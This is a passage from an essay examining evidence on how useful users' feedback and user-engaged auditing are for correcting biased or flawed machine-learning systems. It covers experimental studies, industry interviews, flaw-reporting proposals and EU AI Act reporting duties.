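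Adding more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably fix these misreadings. In an online study with 316 people, a chatbot did better when it first told users what the current explanation could not show and then offered one that could answer their question. A user who reports that "the model always penalises this college" may have seen the explanation of only one decision, which isn't enough to establish a pattern. The developer should ask for the case itself and treat the user's theory about it as a guess.

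### What users' corrections are worth, and how giving them feels

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues measured how much corrections from ordinary users improve a model. They asked people to review 20 emails that a simple model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced the model. Some could correct its answers, some could tell it which words to use instead, and some could do neither. The researchers ran the experiment with a weak model and then a strong one, with 180 people each time, and applied the feedback afterwards.

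| | Accuracy before feedback | After corrected answers | After suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong model | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The weak model gained a lot, but it had been trained on only 16 emails, so one participant's 20 answers more than doubled its training data. The strong model, trained on 200 emails, gained less than a point from corrected answers. A commercial model may have millions of training examples, and adding 20 reports would change almost nothing. Reports about such a model are useful mainly as leads for an investigation.

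Seeing the explanations made almost no difference to the value of the feedback. After the update, the model's accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points depending on whether the people giving feedback had seen the influential words. The result casts doubt on the idea that explanations help users correct a model, though everyone in the study already knew how to tell hockey from baseball. The test also measured overall accuracy, which might not change even if a word that reveals a shortcut matters a lot on other data.

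With the weak model, explanations made participants more frustrated and less trusting, mostly because they exposed how poor the model was. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effect, so the worst combination was an explanation with no way to respond to it. A hospital that displays heatmaps without a way to report odd ones creates this combination. With the strong model, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration.

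Participants in every condition said that being able to give feedback was important, with average ratings of 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7 in the two experiments. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that these ratings don't show how often people would give feedback in practice. The participants were also paid.

Users may stay silent partly because they believe AI systems learn from their mistakes without being told about them. Of the 60 people who had no way to give feedback to the weak model, 53% expected it to get right an email that it had previously got wrong, and some wrote that such programs learn from their mistakes.

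People are also poor judges of whether a model has improved. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people checked a face detector over three rounds, and on average they thought it was getting worse. In the other two, 144 and 94 people checked software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and they thought it was getting better.

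According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback on the face detector lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the experiment's tests are less clear. People who redrew the boxes perceived a greater decline in the system than people who only marked answers as right or wrong did. But by the paper's own account, their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower, and neither was their trust. Everyone in that experiment gave some kind of feedback, so it can't show what would have happened without any. In the two text experiments, which included people who gave no feedback, giving it made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy.

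In all three experiments, people perceived a change that hadn't happened, and I would give this shared result more weight than the disputed one. When users say that a product has improved since they complained, the developer learns something about their mood but very little about the model. The same caution applies to the Basque editors' preference for the corrected article ratings.

### What companies do with the findings

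Some companies recruit users to look for faults instead of waiting for complaints. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 people who had done this at nine technology companies. All 12 worked in the United States and cared about this kind of auditing, so their companies are probably better than average at it.

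All 12 had trouble finding the right users. Half relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers, which tends to bring in people similar to those the company already knows. One American team struggled to find users from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for a sea whose name the two countries dispute. Another team tried to list every relevant combination of identities but was overwhelmed by the number of categories.

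Instructions also involve a trade-off. Users given too little guidance misunderstand the task or leave out details that the developer needs, but those given too much look where the team would have looked anyway. Asking users "is this output biased towards women?" will reveal bias against women if there is any, but may distract them from everything else. Warnings posed the same problem in the experiments on noticing shortcuts.

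Someone then has to decide which reports to believe. Companies usually combine crowd workers' answers by majority vote and exclude workers who repeatedly disagree with the rest. This can discard a valid report when only a few reviewers are able to recognize the problem. Suppose 100 people review a translation and only five of them speak the dialect in which it is an insult. If those five object and nobody else does, the translation passes by 95 votes to five.

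A lone objector can also be wrong, and the developer has to read her reasons to find out, which is slow. One interviewee, facing the prospect of thousands of reports, wondered how he or his colleagues would find the valuable ones. All 12 interviewees said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. When one of them offered developers "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users who disliked the output, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Complaints alone can't supply such a percentage, as the loan example shows.

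Eight of the 12 said that companies prioritize some users' reports over others. One admitted that a complaint from researchers at a major institute would come before the same complaint from a single user at a community college, and called this "yelling power". Another said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside the product's target audience. A third person said that data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study with a new community, but that this evidence didn't exist because the company had never counted that community among its users.

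This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against group bias, because the people the model treats worst may well have the least influence. Measuring the gap directly would help, but it requires knowing users' race, sex or age, and all 12 interviewees described legal or privacy obstacles to collecting some of that information.

Publicity can discourage companies from working with users or push them to do it. Six interviewees mentioned the risk of bad press as an obstacle. At one company, users had searched for the worst thing the model could do and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Another company had started working with users only because of public pressure. Deng and colleagues suggest an arrangement used in computer security, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the company pays the finder and gets a fixed time to repair it, and the finder may publish if it doesn't.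 I think the deadline is the important part, because without one a user who reports privately has no leverage.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) similarly proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a shared channel that sends each report to every company it may concern. The shared channel would suit reports of shortcuts in foundation models.

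Neither Deng's interviews nor Shen's cases give the share of reports that led to a change. That figure would be better evidence of how well the safeguard works than anything else in this literature. A company could publish how many reports it received, how many it investigated, how many were right and how many led to a correction that passed a test, without revealing much about its models.

### Legal duties to pass reports on

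The EU's AI Act turns parts of this chain into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, which the Act calls deployers, to monitor it and inform the provider where relevant. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must also tell the authorities and stop using it.
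- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the gravest cases.
- Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

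The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

The duty in Article 26 would be the most useful of these for the hospital with the arthritis model, because it obliges the hospital to pass on what its staff notice. But a radiographer's remark about a bright corner on a heatmap falls far short of a serious incident, and none of the four articles entitles her to a reply. Article 86 would generally not help the patient either, because the uses it covers do not include ordinary medical diagnosis.

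Discrimination can count as a serious incident, since the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. But someone first has to show that it happened. An applicant can't show a gap like the lender's on her own, because that takes data on thousands of decisions, which the deployer holds. Article 86 would give her an explanation of her own case, but one case isn't enough to show the gap.

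### Who does the work

Even if users' reports work, relying on them is open to a moral objection. The people best placed to notice that a system mistreats a group often belong to that group. If a safeguard depends on their reports, they have to find the fault, document it and argue for a correction, usually without pay, after the system has already harmed them. Relying on reports also lets a company treat silence as approval. Deng and colleagues add that searching for offensive outputs means reading a lot of them, and compare the possible psychological harm with that suffered by content moderators.

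The usual reply is that users know things developers don't, and the evidence for this is good. One of Deng's interviewees brought native speakers into the process because nobody on the development team spoke the language. Another team used fictional profiles to imagine its users and found that the profiles contained only what the team already believed.

But this reply justifies only asking users, not leaving the work to them. All 12 of Deng's interviewees paid the people they recruited, so payment is evidently practical, at least when the company sets the task. Payment is harder to arrange when users choose what to investigate. One interviewee didn't know whether to pay people for time, for conversation or for hypotheses.

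Group bias is visible mainly in aggregate, which suggests a fairer way to divide the work between users and companies. Users can recognise that a translation is an insult or that a college is a women's college, and a company that seeks out this knowledge should pay them for it. Whoever holds the records should compare error rates across thousands of decisions. A lender shouldn't wait for women to complain before it counts its own refusals, because each woman can hardly detect the bias from her own case.
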